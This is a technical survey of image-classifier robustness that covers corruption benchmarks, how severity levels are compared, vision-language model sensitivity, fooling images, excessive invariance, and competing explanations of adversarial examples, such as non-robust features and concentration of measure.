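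| Corruption | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise | 75.5% | 62% | 54% | 40% | 23% | 9% |
| ImageNet, motion blur | 75.5% | 65% | 58% | 44% | 28% | 20% |
| ImageNet, JPEG | 75.5% | 65% | 61% | 58% | 47% | 34% |
| ImageNet, fog | 75.5% | 64% | 61% | 55% | 49% | 36% |
| ImageNet, covering patch | 75.5% | 72% | 69% | 67% | 63% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 94.6% | 82% | 67% | 53% | 46% | 40% |
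| CIFAR-10, motion blur | 94.6% | 91% | 86% | 80% | 80% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10, JPEG | 94.6% | 85% | 78% | 75% | 72% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 94.6% | 94% | 93% | 91% | 88% | 76% |

Gaussian noise sharply reduces accuracy at low severities on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression also causes much of its accuracy loss at the first two severities, and accuracy then declines slowly. Fog has little effect on CIFAR-10 until the highest severity. On ImageNet, all four standard corruptions reduce accuracy by at least 10 points at the lowest severity. As severity increases, accuracy falls steeply under noise and motion blur and more gradually under fog.

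Averaged over ten corruptions at severity 3, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 53.2% for this classifier and from 79.7% to 56.7% for a linear classifier on the same encoder without the concepts. The concept scores are therefore not the main cause of these losses.

Small amounts of noise greatly reduced the accuracy of older networks. In *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild* (2016), Rodner, Simon and colleagues set 4% of the pixels in bird photographs to black. This lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points for AlexNet and GoogLeNet and about 10 for VGG-19, although a person would hardly notice the black pixels.

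### Which classes the predictions move to

Classifiers often assign damaged images to a few classes, as they do images with a universal perturbation. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) tested two convolutional networks and two transformers on damaged CIFAR-10 images. Severe noise often increased the share of images classified as *frog*, and blur often increased the share classified as *cat*. Pixelation moved many images into a small set of classes, but changing the brightness hardly affected how often the classifiers predicted each class.

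Islam and colleagues suggest that some of these shifts occur because the corrupted image looks like the predicted class. A bird in heavy noise resembles a frog in vegetation, and a dog at low contrast becomes a silhouette that could be a black cat. The classes that predictions shift towards also depend on the dataset. On MNIST, impulse noise and brightness shifted predictions towards *8*, as noise can fill the gaps in a 5, while rotation shifted them towards *2*.

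*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found the same preferred class in an older experiment with a single network, a ResNet-56. Gaussian noise led the network to misclassify many CIFAR-10 images as frogs. Its accuracy was much higher on real frogs than on the other classes, but this is weak evidence that it recognises frogs well, because it labelled so many other noisy images as frogs too.

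### Comparing severities

Severity 3 of one corruption need not be as strong as severity 3 of another. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to photographs from another collection and measured how far each level changes the image. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is the L2 length of the change on a logarithmic scale:

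$$\text{PSNR} = -20 \log_{10}\frac{\|δ\|_2}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the image. The unit is the decibel (dB), and a lower number means a larger change. At 20 dB, a typical value changes by 0.1.

By this measure, the heaviest JPEG compression (24.4 dB) changes an image less than the lightest Gaussian noise (22.3 dB), and the lightest fog (13.9 dB) changes it more than Gaussian noise at severity 3 (15.8 dB). But by LPIPS, the learned measure of visual difference, the heaviest JPEG compression changes an image as much as Gaussian noise at severity 2, and the lightest fog changes it less than the lightest Gaussian noise.

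Even within one corruption, a higher severity level does not always distort the image more. Elastic stretching has an LPIPS of 0.51 at severity 2 but 0.21 at severity 3. In the CIFAR-10 measurements by Zhang and colleagues, motion blur has the same PSNR at severities 3 and 4, which explains why accuracy doesn't change between them.

Matching the size of the change doesn't make corruptions equally hard either. Zhang and colleagues measured the PSNR of each corruption and its structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and is 1 for identical images. These are their ImageNet values at severity 5, with the accuracy of the same CLIP-based classifier:

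| Corruption | PSNR | SSIM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering patch | 11.8 dB | 0.67 | 54% |
| Fog | 12.2 dB | 0.47 | 36% |
| Random black pixels | 12.8 dB | 0.30 | 30% |
| Gaussian noise | 13.4 dB | 0.17 | 9% |
| Motion blur | 18.0 dB | 0.47 | 20% |
| JPEG compression | 24.7 dB | 0.71 | 34% |

The first four have nearly the same PSNR, but accuracy ranges from 9% to 54%. Structural similarity ranks those four correctly by accuracy, but not the others. Fog and motion blur have the same structural similarity, yet their accuracies differ by 16 points, and JPEG compression scores better than the covering patch but causes far more errors.

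Similarity scores don't match human judgement across corruption types either. In *RobustSpring* (2025), a test for programs that estimate motion and depth, noise had to lower structural similarity to 0.2 to look about as strong as other corruptions did at 0.7. In a small study with 140 comparisons, people agreed with the chosen strengths 87% of the time on average.

In *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness*, Drenkow and Unberath (2025) compared four image quality scores with the predictions of three networks on ImageNet-C. The scores rate an image without comparing it to the undamaged original. Across the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, the rank correlation between quality and accuracy ranged from 0.01 to 0.43 in absolute value, where 1 is perfect agreement. For single images, the scores separated correct from incorrect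 predictions little better than chance. Drenkow and Unberath explain that a quality score and a network need not depend on the same features of an image. This argument shows only that the two can disagree, so the measurements are better evidence that they do.

An alternative is to define severity by a physical quantity. *AegisBench* (2026), a test for finding people in aerial photographs, sets its three levels of low light at exposure losses of 1.6, 2.9 and 4.5 stops, where each stop halves the light. Readers can check that each level is darker than the last, but they can't use stops to compare the severity of low light with that of blur.

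Becker and colleagues propose grouping corruptions by physical cause as well as by appearance. Their four causes are the environment, the sensor and optics, image processing, and faults in transfer or other parts of the system. Defocus, camera motion and smoothing by the camera's software all produce blur, but the blur varies across the image in different ways. A network that handles one may fail on another. The grouping hasn't been tested on classifiers, because their experiments used object detectors.

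### Vision-language models

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested how often small changes to an image alter a vision-language model's answer. They asked Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, multiple-choice questions about 3,500 images in each of four runs, and took the option it gave the highest probability as its answer.

| Change to the image | Changed images with a new answer | Images with at least one new answer |
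|---|---|---|
| Text naming an answer | 19.2% | 23.9% |
| Random text | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| Empty text box | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Rotation | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| Rescaling | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Cyclic shift | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Padding or cropping | 6.5% | 16.9% |
| All changes, including rescaling with padding | 7.9% | 37.6% |

At least one change altered the predicted class for 37.6% of the images. Trying more changes can raise this share but not lower it, so it isn't comparable with results from a different set of changes. Of all the changed images, 7.9% got a new prediction.

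Adding text that named an answer was about three times as disruptive as shifting the image and about one and a half times as disruptive as rotating it. Random text in the same position had a third of the effect, so covering part of the picture explains little of the effect. Wani and colleagues conclude that the model treats the text as an instruction. But when the model's original answer was right and the text named a wrong one, the answer changed in only 10.7% of cases.

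*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models, with up to 30 billion weights, on 49 types of image change. Of these, 42 have three levels of severity and the other seven, such as flipping the image, are either on or off, which gives 133 settings. The main results are averages over nine models on 869 questions from MMBench, a test of perception and reasoning.

The lightest glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 percentage points, while the heaviest darkening lowered it by only 1.6. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling the image or stretching it elastically. Saxena and colleagues suggest that such changes disturb the small patches a transformer cuts the image into, whereas darkening leaves the arrangement within each patch intact. Glass blur lowered accuracy less at the middle and high severity levels than at the lowest. The way the levels are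 defined may contribute to this, since Becker and colleagues found that the PSNR of glass blur doesn't fall steadily with severity either.

Turning the image upside down lowered the score by 10.3 points and inverting its colours lowered it by 10.1, larger drops than most severe corruptions caused. Saxena and colleagues attribute the first result to strong expectations about which way up things are. Some of the loss may have a simpler cause, because flipping an image can change the correct answer to a question about position, and inverting its colours can change the correct answer to a question about colour.

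The accuracy lost to corruption also depends on how much a question requires the image. Without any image, accuracy fell by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, whose harder questions rely more on reasoning. Corruption can therefore remove little accuracy on such questions unless it misleads the model. Qwen3-VL-4B's average accuracy on MMMU-Pro even rose by about half a point under corruption, a difference of two or three answers out of 532.

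### What an average conceals

A model can lose little accuracy on average but a lot under a few corruptions. Over the 133 settings on MMBench, Molmo2-8B lost only about 2 points of accuracy on average, but 33.9 in its worst setting. About 90% of the light corruptions lowered its accuracy by at most one point. If the program that prepares images for the model uses a harmful form of resampling, every image is affected, and the average loss doesn't indicate how much accuracy the model will lose.

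Average accuracy can also rise when robustness to one corruption falls sharply. In the CIFAR-10 results of Yin and colleagues, training on noise improved accuracy under shot noise but reduced it in fog, and the average of the two still rose by about three points. The ImageNet-C result also depends on its mix of corruption types. The mCE gives each of the 15 types the same weight, so noise, with three types, counts three times as much as fog, with one, regardless of how often a particular camera encounters either.

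Accuracy doesn't show how many predictions changed, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right offset each other. In the experiment by Wani and colleagues, shifts turned 694 right answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into right ones. Rodner and colleagues found that mirroring photographs of birds changed the class VGG-19 predicted for 10% of them but lowered its accuracy only from 81.29% to 81.15%.

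An average also doesn't show which images are at risk. Rodner and colleagues ranked the bird photographs by how much very faint noise changed the network's score. The most sensitive photographs tended to show birds with little contrast, and the network had often classified them with high confidence before the noise was added. Birds with distinctive colour patterns were the least affected.

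## Large changes that leave the predicted class the same

An image can change beyond recognition, or come to show something else, while its predicted class stays the same. Neither the flip rate nor robust accuracy measures this failure.

### Meaningless images with a confident class

A classifier can give its predicted class a very high probability even when the image shows nothing. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for such images with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm stores the image with the highest probability so far for each class, makes randomly altered copies, and replaces a stored image whenever a copy gets a higher probability for that class. On a small MNIST network, images of pure static reached 99.99% for every digit in fewer than 50 rounds. Static worked less well on AlexNet, where the median probability over the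 1,000 ImageNet classes was 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although 45 classes reached 99%.

A second version of the search drew patterns with repetition and symmetry, and the classifier's median confidence was 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. People couldn't name the class of these images, but many contained some of its features, such as red stitching on white for *baseball*. The search only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, so the rest of the object can be missing.

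Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, found the same weakness in newer networks with a simpler search. The search starts with a black image, sets one colour value of one pixel to a random number, and keeps the change if the network gives the chosen class a higher probability. After 50,000 attempts per class, the median probability was 98.02% on a ResNet-50 and 99.61% on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, with only 1.25% and 3.62% of the pixels changed, respectively. Gupta and colleagues then retrained the networks with such images as an extra class. This lowered the median probability for evolved static on the ResNet-50 from 79.51% to 2.60%, but their own search still exceeded 99% on both networks with 150,000 attempts.

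### Replacing the picture but not the output

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, describe a network as excessively invariant if its output stays the same when an image changes in ways that matter for the task. To demonstrate this, they built an ImageNet network $F$ that can also run backwards. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, uses 1,000 of them as logits ($z_s$) and ignores the others ($z_n$) when it assigns a class. They combined the logits of one image with the ignored numbers $\tilde{z}_n$ of another and computed

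$$x^* = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde{z}_n).$$

In one experiment, a new image looked like the second of two images but had exactly the logits of the first, so the classifier predicted the same class for it as for the first. A gradient search had nearly the same effect on an ordinary ResNet-152.

Many images must share the same logits, because 1,000 numbers can't record everything in an image with more than 100,000 values. Surprisingly, the logits leave out most of what a person sees. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, which gives a network little reason to use further evidence once it can predict the class. In one test, they added a pixel to each MNIST digit at a position that revealed the class. A ResNet trained on these images made no errors on them, but misclassified 73.8% of test digits without the pixel.

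Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, changed a photograph of a goose step by step into one of a Scottish terrier. A small step perpendicular to the gradient of the probability of *goose* hardly changes that probability, and an image with 150,528 values has 150,527 independent directions of this kind. Their search therefore moves towards the terrier photograph but removes the part of each step along the gradient. A small correction keeps the probability of *goose* high. The final image looks like a terrier, but a ResNet-50 with standard training still classifies it as a goose with high probability. The network also classifies every image on the straight line from the original photograph to the final image as a goose with high probability.

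Across about 1,000 starting photographs, the final images differed from their targets by about 2/255 per value. The terrier classified as a goose is therefore also a small adversarial perturbation of the terrier photograph. Jacobsen and colleagues note that, in general, one misclassified image can illustrate either failure, depending on which original it is compared with. The goose experiment adds the finding that the *goose* region extends without a break from the goose photograph almost to the terrier photograph.

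### Running the gradient search in reverse

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, reverse both conditions of the usual search. The perturbation must have at least a certain magnitude $m$, and the class must stay the same:

$$\min_{δ} L(x + δ, y) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|δ\|_p \ge m.$$

The steps are those of a targeted search aimed at the image's own class, but without a projection to keep the perturbation small.

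One study tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs on Inception v3, a convolutional network. Nearly all the photographs kept their predicted class when the changes had magnitudes up to 16/255. At 80/255, ten times the usual limit, about 81% kept it, and about 91% did with a version of the method that also used the gradients of earlier steps. Three other networks classified fewer than 5% of the heavily changed images correctly.

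*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) compared these changes with random noise on CIFAR-10. At an L2 length of 16, the attacked network still predicted the right class for every image in the test, with a probability of about 1. A separately trained network was right for 48.5% of the same images. With Gaussian noise of the same length, that second network was right for only about 15%, so the computed changes damage the picture less than noise does. They are unusual because the attacked network's prediction stays the same. A pilot with five people also found a gap between people and the attacked network, but it was too small to show whether noise was also worse for people.

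This kind of insensitivity seems largely specific to each network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) constructs images that produce the same activations in a late layer as a given photograph. People can't recognise images made to match the photograph in a single network, but images made to match it in several networks at once can look natural.

### The perceptual manifold

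These searches show that such images exist, but not how much of the input space they occupy. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study this through a class's perceptual manifold, the set of all inputs that the network assigns to the class with a probability above 0.9:

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\},$$

where $D$ is the number of values in an image. To sample this set, they start with a random image whose values are drawn evenly from 0 to 1. They follow the gradient that raises the probability of class $c$, clip the values to the valid range after each step, and stop when the probability passes 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times.

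The participation ratio measures in how many directions the samples vary. If $λ_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th of $D$ suitably chosen perpendicular directions, the ratio is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j λ_j\big)^2}{\sum_j λ_j^2}.$$

Samples that vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others have a ratio of $k$. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variation is in one direction.

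| Network and images | Values per image | Ratio, network's samples | Ratio, photographs of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gives about 20 for CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 500 for the network's samples. The ImageNet experiment uses a probability threshold of 0.8, and the CLIP experiment requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 between image and text. A string of random letters gave about the same ratio as "a photo of a bedroom".

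Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently assign exponentially more images to a class than people do, and that this is why adversarial perturbations exist. If a class fills nearly the whole input space, every image is close to an image in that class.

### The toy model

To connect dimension with distance, they replace the perceptual manifold with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position in the input space. The expected squared distance from a random image is about

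$$\frac{D - d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, and it shrinks as $d$ grows. For CIFAR-10, with radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance falls from about 500 at low dimensions to about 50 when $d = D$. (The formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and gives only about 11 at $d = D$.)

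The fall in squared distance depends on the ellipsoid's size as well as its dimension. If the radius were 1 in all 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance would still be about 468. The model also doesn't explain why measured distances are so much smaller. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while the boundary distances measured near CIFAR-10 images in networks with standard training are mostly below 0.25.

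### Eighteen networks

Salvatore and colleagues tested their account on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from zero to over 70%. More robust networks tended to have lower participation ratios, and the most robust had ratios of about 250. The squared distance from a random image to the sample it led to was near zero for the networks with the highest ratios and about 600 for those with the lowest.

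Most samples looked like noise, even for fairly robust networks. The exceptions came from classes with low ratios in the most robust networks. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, people could recognise samples of *horse*, *dog* and *deer*, whose ratios were 140, 133 and 80.

### What the participation ratio measures

The high ratios may come largely from the random starting images. A million images of pure noise would have a measured ratio of about $3{,}072 / (1 + 3{,}072/10^6)$, or 3,063, almost the same as the 3,060 for the standard CIFAR-10 network. For ImageNet, the same formula gives about 130,800. The search barely changes the images for networks with high ratios, so its samples are still nearly pure noise and keep the spread of the starting images.

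The result still shows that a small change can move almost any random image into any class, but the ratio adds little to this finding about distance. When the search has to move farther, the samples lose more of their original noise, which alone can lower the ratio. The method therefore partly produces the link between distance and dimension across the 18 networks.

In the ordinary sense of dimension, every network's perceptual manifold has all 3,072 dimensions, because an image with a probability above 0.9 stays above 0.9 after a sufficiently small change in any direction. The set of images that people recognise as cats also has 3,072 dimensions, since people still recognise the cat when faint noise is added. The figure of 10 to 20 dimensions describes photographs in a dataset, which are only a small part of that set.

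Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, also found evidence of high dimension, using a method that doesn't depend on noise. They started from training photographs of other classes and searched for the target class only within a random flat slice through each photograph. Two flat spaces generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least that of the whole space, as a line and a plane do in three dimensions. A class's dimension can therefore be estimated by subtracting the dimension of the smallest slice in which the search reliably reaches the class from that of the whole space. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the estimate was more than 3,000 for every class.

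However, in that study, the networks that were more robust to Gaussian noise and common corruptions had higher dimensions. The two studies measure different kinds of robustness and define dimension differently, so both results can be right. Together, they are evidence against a general rule that lower dimension makes a network more robust.

The fixed threshold also affects the comparison. Networks with standard training often give correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs a probability of at least 95%, whereas robust networks typically give them 60% to 70%. A 90% threshold therefore excludes typical photographs of the class for a robust network, and the search must go further to reach that threshold. For CLIP, photographs that match a simple description typically score about 0.3, half the threshold used for that model.

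Even without these problems, the correlation would not show that high dimension causes adversarial vulnerability. Adversarial training moves boundaries away from images, which could raise robust accuracy and lower the participation ratio at the same time. The 18 networks also differ in architecture and training data, and the search sometimes needed added noise or momentum, mostly for the more robust networks. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy had participation ratios from 1,397 to 3,016, so moderate robustness doesn't require a low ratio. A better test would be to lower the dimension without adversarial training and see whether robust accuracy rises.

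### How resistance to small changes can hide large ones

Adversarial training also teaches a network to keep its prediction when a change within the training limit gives the image a new true class. If the smallest such change has size $ε^*$, a network robust beyond $ε^*$ must misclassify at least one image whose true class has changed, while a network robust only to changes smaller than $ε^*$ may still misclassify images after larger changes that leave the true class the same. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that avoids this conflict is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

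Researchers tested the conflict on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each of 100 digits, a program found a similar training digit of another class, aligned the two, and changed the original to look more like the other, within an L-infinity limit of 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. In a study with 40 people, at least 70% agreed on a new digit for 37% of the images changed by the program and 88% of those changed by hand.

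A mathematical proof showed that one network's accuracy on the test set was at least 87% under any change of up to 0.4. The network gave 96% of the automatically generated images their original label, but agreed with people on only 63% of them. On the handmade images, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the changed images keep their original labels.

Networks with standard training did better than adversarially trained ones on images whose true class had changed. At a limit of 0.3, one standard network agreed with people on 33% of these images, while a network adversarially trained at that limit agreed on none. These results are based on few images, because only 21 of the 100 automatic changes at 0.3 altered people's answers. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) also found that robust classifiers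 were more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones.

Overly large limits explain only part of this problem, since even training with limits below 0.1 made it worse. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that robust networks rely on features that resist small changes and predict the label in the dataset, but don't define the class. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, though networks trained with large limits still did worse than an undefended network.

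On ImageNet, the evidence about adversarial training is mixed. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured the average probability of the original class over triangles with corners at a photograph and two of their final images. Adversarial training raised this average from 0.56 to 0.83 for a ResNet-50, making the network less sensitive to these large changes, but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.59 for DeiT-S, a transformer.

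Adversarial training can also bring a network closer to human vision. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which people tried to recognise images made to match a photograph in one layer of a network. Images matched in deep layers looked like noise, and people did little better than chance. Of the training methods compared, adversarial training made the images most recognisable. This is compatible with the MNIST results because the recognition test did not limit the size of a change, while Tramèr and colleagues looked for small changes that alter the true class.

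The conflict matters more when the limit on the perturbation is larger. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, attacks made the original class unclear in only a small share of the test images. Tramèr and colleagues point to defences that aim to resist perturbations of up to 32/255, which can turn an image of one class into a recognisable image of another.

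## Competing explanations of the sensitivity

Researchers agree that small adversarial perturbations exist for almost every trained classifier, but they disagree about why. Some explanations are based on the data. They hold that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class, and that networks learn to use these patterns although people don't. If so, a perturbation towards *dog* should contain something that real photographs of dogs also contain, and separately trained networks should share weaknesses. Other explanations are based on geometry. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every point of a large region can lie close to its edge. Even a perfect classifier would then have class boundaries close to most images, and sensitivity should grow with the number of pixel values. Some recent papers look for the cause in neurons that represent many features at once.

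### Patterns that predict the class

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does after the worst perturbation within the limit:

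$$E[y\,f(x)] > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad E\big[\min_{δ}\, y\,f(x + δ)\big] > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Standard training uses any useful feature to lower the loss, whether or not a person could see it.

Their main experiment tests whether such features exist in real photographs:

1. Train a network on ordinary images.
2. For each training image, pick a new class and search for a small perturbation that makes the network predict it. On CIFAR-10, the L2 limit was 0.5.
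3. Label the perturbed image with the new class. A picture that still looks like a cat may now have the label *dog*.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels alone.
5. Test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues picked the new classes at random or by a fixed rule, such as relabelling every cat as a dog. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned from the visible objects would classify real cats as dogs and get almost every image wrong.

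| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in real images of the new class. When the new class is chosen at random, a little of the accuracy could come from visible features that the perturbation slightly strengthens. That cannot explain the result when the new class is chosen by a fixed rule, because the visible features then point to the wrong class.

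The experiment also helps explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images. The first network's perturbations worked more often on the architectures that reached higher accuracy on ordinary images.

In their answer to *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Ilyas and colleagues respond to the objection that the new network merely copies the old one. They point out that the experiment works even when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network can't be recovering the old one's weights. It must be learning the same features, as they claim. Those features must also occur in the test images, which are ordinary photographs.

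### Perturbations without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that work on one network but teach a new one nothing useful. The search lowers the loss of the new class on the attacked network while also lowering the loss of the true class on ten other networks. This removes patterns that the other networks would recognise. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255:

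| | Ordinary search | Nakkiran's search |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success on a freshly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network's accuracy, correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| New network's accuracy, shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Shifted labels follow the fixed rule, so a high score on them means that the network learned from the visible objects. Even with the ordinary search, the visible objects had more influence here than the perturbations. With an L2 limit of 2.5, the perturbations had more influence, and the network scored 33.2% on correct labels and 27.3% on shifted ones. How much the new network learns from the perturbations therefore depends on how the experimenter makes them.

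Nakkiran also shows that a network can be sensitive even when the data contain no faint patterns to learn. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a linear classifier could tolerate changes of up to 0.9 per pixel value. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 was then enough to alter its prediction for almost every test image. The network was robust after one pass over the training images and became sensitive as its decision boundary changed to fit the wrong labels.

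Ilyas and colleagues reply that they never claimed non-robust features were the only cause of the sensitivity. They add that perturbations that don't transfer to other networks also don't help a new network learn to classify ordinary images, as their account predicts. The two results are compatible, but the ordinary search produced transferable patterns by default, whereas Nakkiran needed ten extra networks to avoid them. This suggests that perturbations from standard searches usually contain some useful features.

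### How useful the features are

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built training images that match the originals only in the numbers a network computes just before its last layer. When that network had been adversarially trained, the new images contained mainly robust features, and standard training on them produced a fairly robust classifier. When the network had received standard training, the images contained mainly non-robust features, and the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

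In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks without labels on either robust or non-robust images, for instance by having them remove noise from pictures. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and compared its accuracy with that achieved using ordinary images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, non-robust images gave 64.5% of the ordinary accuracy when networks were trained with labels, but only 14.1% when they were trained to remove noise. Robust images gave 88.0% with labels and 86.1% with noise removal.

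Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that help with only one way of training. This limits the sense in which the features are "useful", but it doesn't overturn the relabelling experiment, because Li and colleagues took the features from networks trained with labels, and a pattern can predict the class without helping to remove noise. Their finding that classifiers trained on robust images had little robustness left under AutoAttack is more damaging to the original paper, because it shows that removing non-robust features from the data does not produce a reliably robust network.

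The features may not be entirely meaningless to people. In an experiment described in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), people guessed which label a computer had given to adversarial images, and for most of the images they chose correctly more often than chance. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are tied to visible, meaningful ones.

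### Almost every point is near the edge

The geometric explanation rests on an effect called concentration of measure. On a globe with a radius of 1, the southern half plus a strip of width 0.1 north of the equator covers about 55% of the surface. On a sphere of the same radius in 3,072 dimensions, the corresponding region leaves out fewer than one point in seven million, because a single coordinate of a random point is typically only about 0.018 in size.

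If a classifier labeled the northern half of the sphere *cat*, nearly every cat would be within 0.1 of the boundary. As with Gaussian noise, no other boundary that halves the sphere would leave more cats farther away than that.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a similar result for images with values between 0 and 1. They assume that the classifier gives class $c$ no more than half of the input space, and that the probability density of the class's images never exceeds a number $U_c$. The density is 1 everywhere if the images are spread evenly over the whole space. A random image of class $c$ is then either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of another class with a probability of at least

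$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-πε^2}}{2πε}.$$

This version uses the exponent corrected by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. With $U_c = 1$ and ε = 1, the probability is 99.3%, however many pixels the images have.

The theorem covers every rule that assigns one class to each image, including a person's judgement. People seem to keep their answers under most changes this small, although researchers cannot use gradient search to find the worst change for a person. If people do keep their answers under all such changes, natural images must violate one of the theorem's assumptions, probably that $U_c$ is moderate. For example, if the CIFAR-10 images of a class filled a box whose sides were half the range from black to white, the density in the box would be $2^{3072}$, or about $10^{925}$. The theorem would then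 guarantee nothing below an L2 distance of about 26, which is more than 100 times the typical boundary distance under standard training.

Shafahi and colleagues discuss this limitation. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that doubling the width and height doubles the L2 distance at which changes of class become unavoidable, so extra dimensions of this kind don't make robust classification harder. But networks with standard training were far more sensitive on the enlarged digits, which suggests a weakness in the training. They also compared CIFAR-10 with digits enlarged to about the same number of values. The CIFAR-10 networks were much more sensitive, with or without adversarial training, so Shafahi and colleagues attribute more of the difference to the variety of the images than to their dimension. *Empirically Measuring Concentration*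 (2019) estimated the effect on real datasets and concluded that it is not the sole reason for the sensitivity of existing classifiers.

### The same pictures at higher resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumption on photographs of seeds, photographs of food and pictures from ten image generators. For each class, they computed the volume of the smallest box that contains its images and is aligned with the directions in which they vary. For the seeds, the box had the same volume as a cube with sides of about 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96 by 96. For classes this compact, the theorem guarantees nothing at the distances where attacks succeed. The boxes are probably too small, because the researchers produced at least 30,000 images per class by altering a much smaller number of originals, but even sides of 0.5 would make the guarantee useless.

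Compact classes make a robust classifier possible in principle. In 2023, Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved that robustness requires at least one class to occupy a volume that shrinks exponentially with dimension, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues explain. Robustness is guaranteed only if the classes are also well separated, which is hard to check for photographs.

The researchers then trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four resolutions, combining four architectures with standard training and three defences. For the most robust network at each resolution, they report the mean squared change that was enough to cause an error in 90% of correctly classified images. Converted to the measures used here, the results are:

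| Pictures | Typical change per value, 64 pixels wide | Typical change per value, 400 pixels wide | L2 length, 64 pixels wide | L2 length, 400 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6/255 | 1.7/255 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
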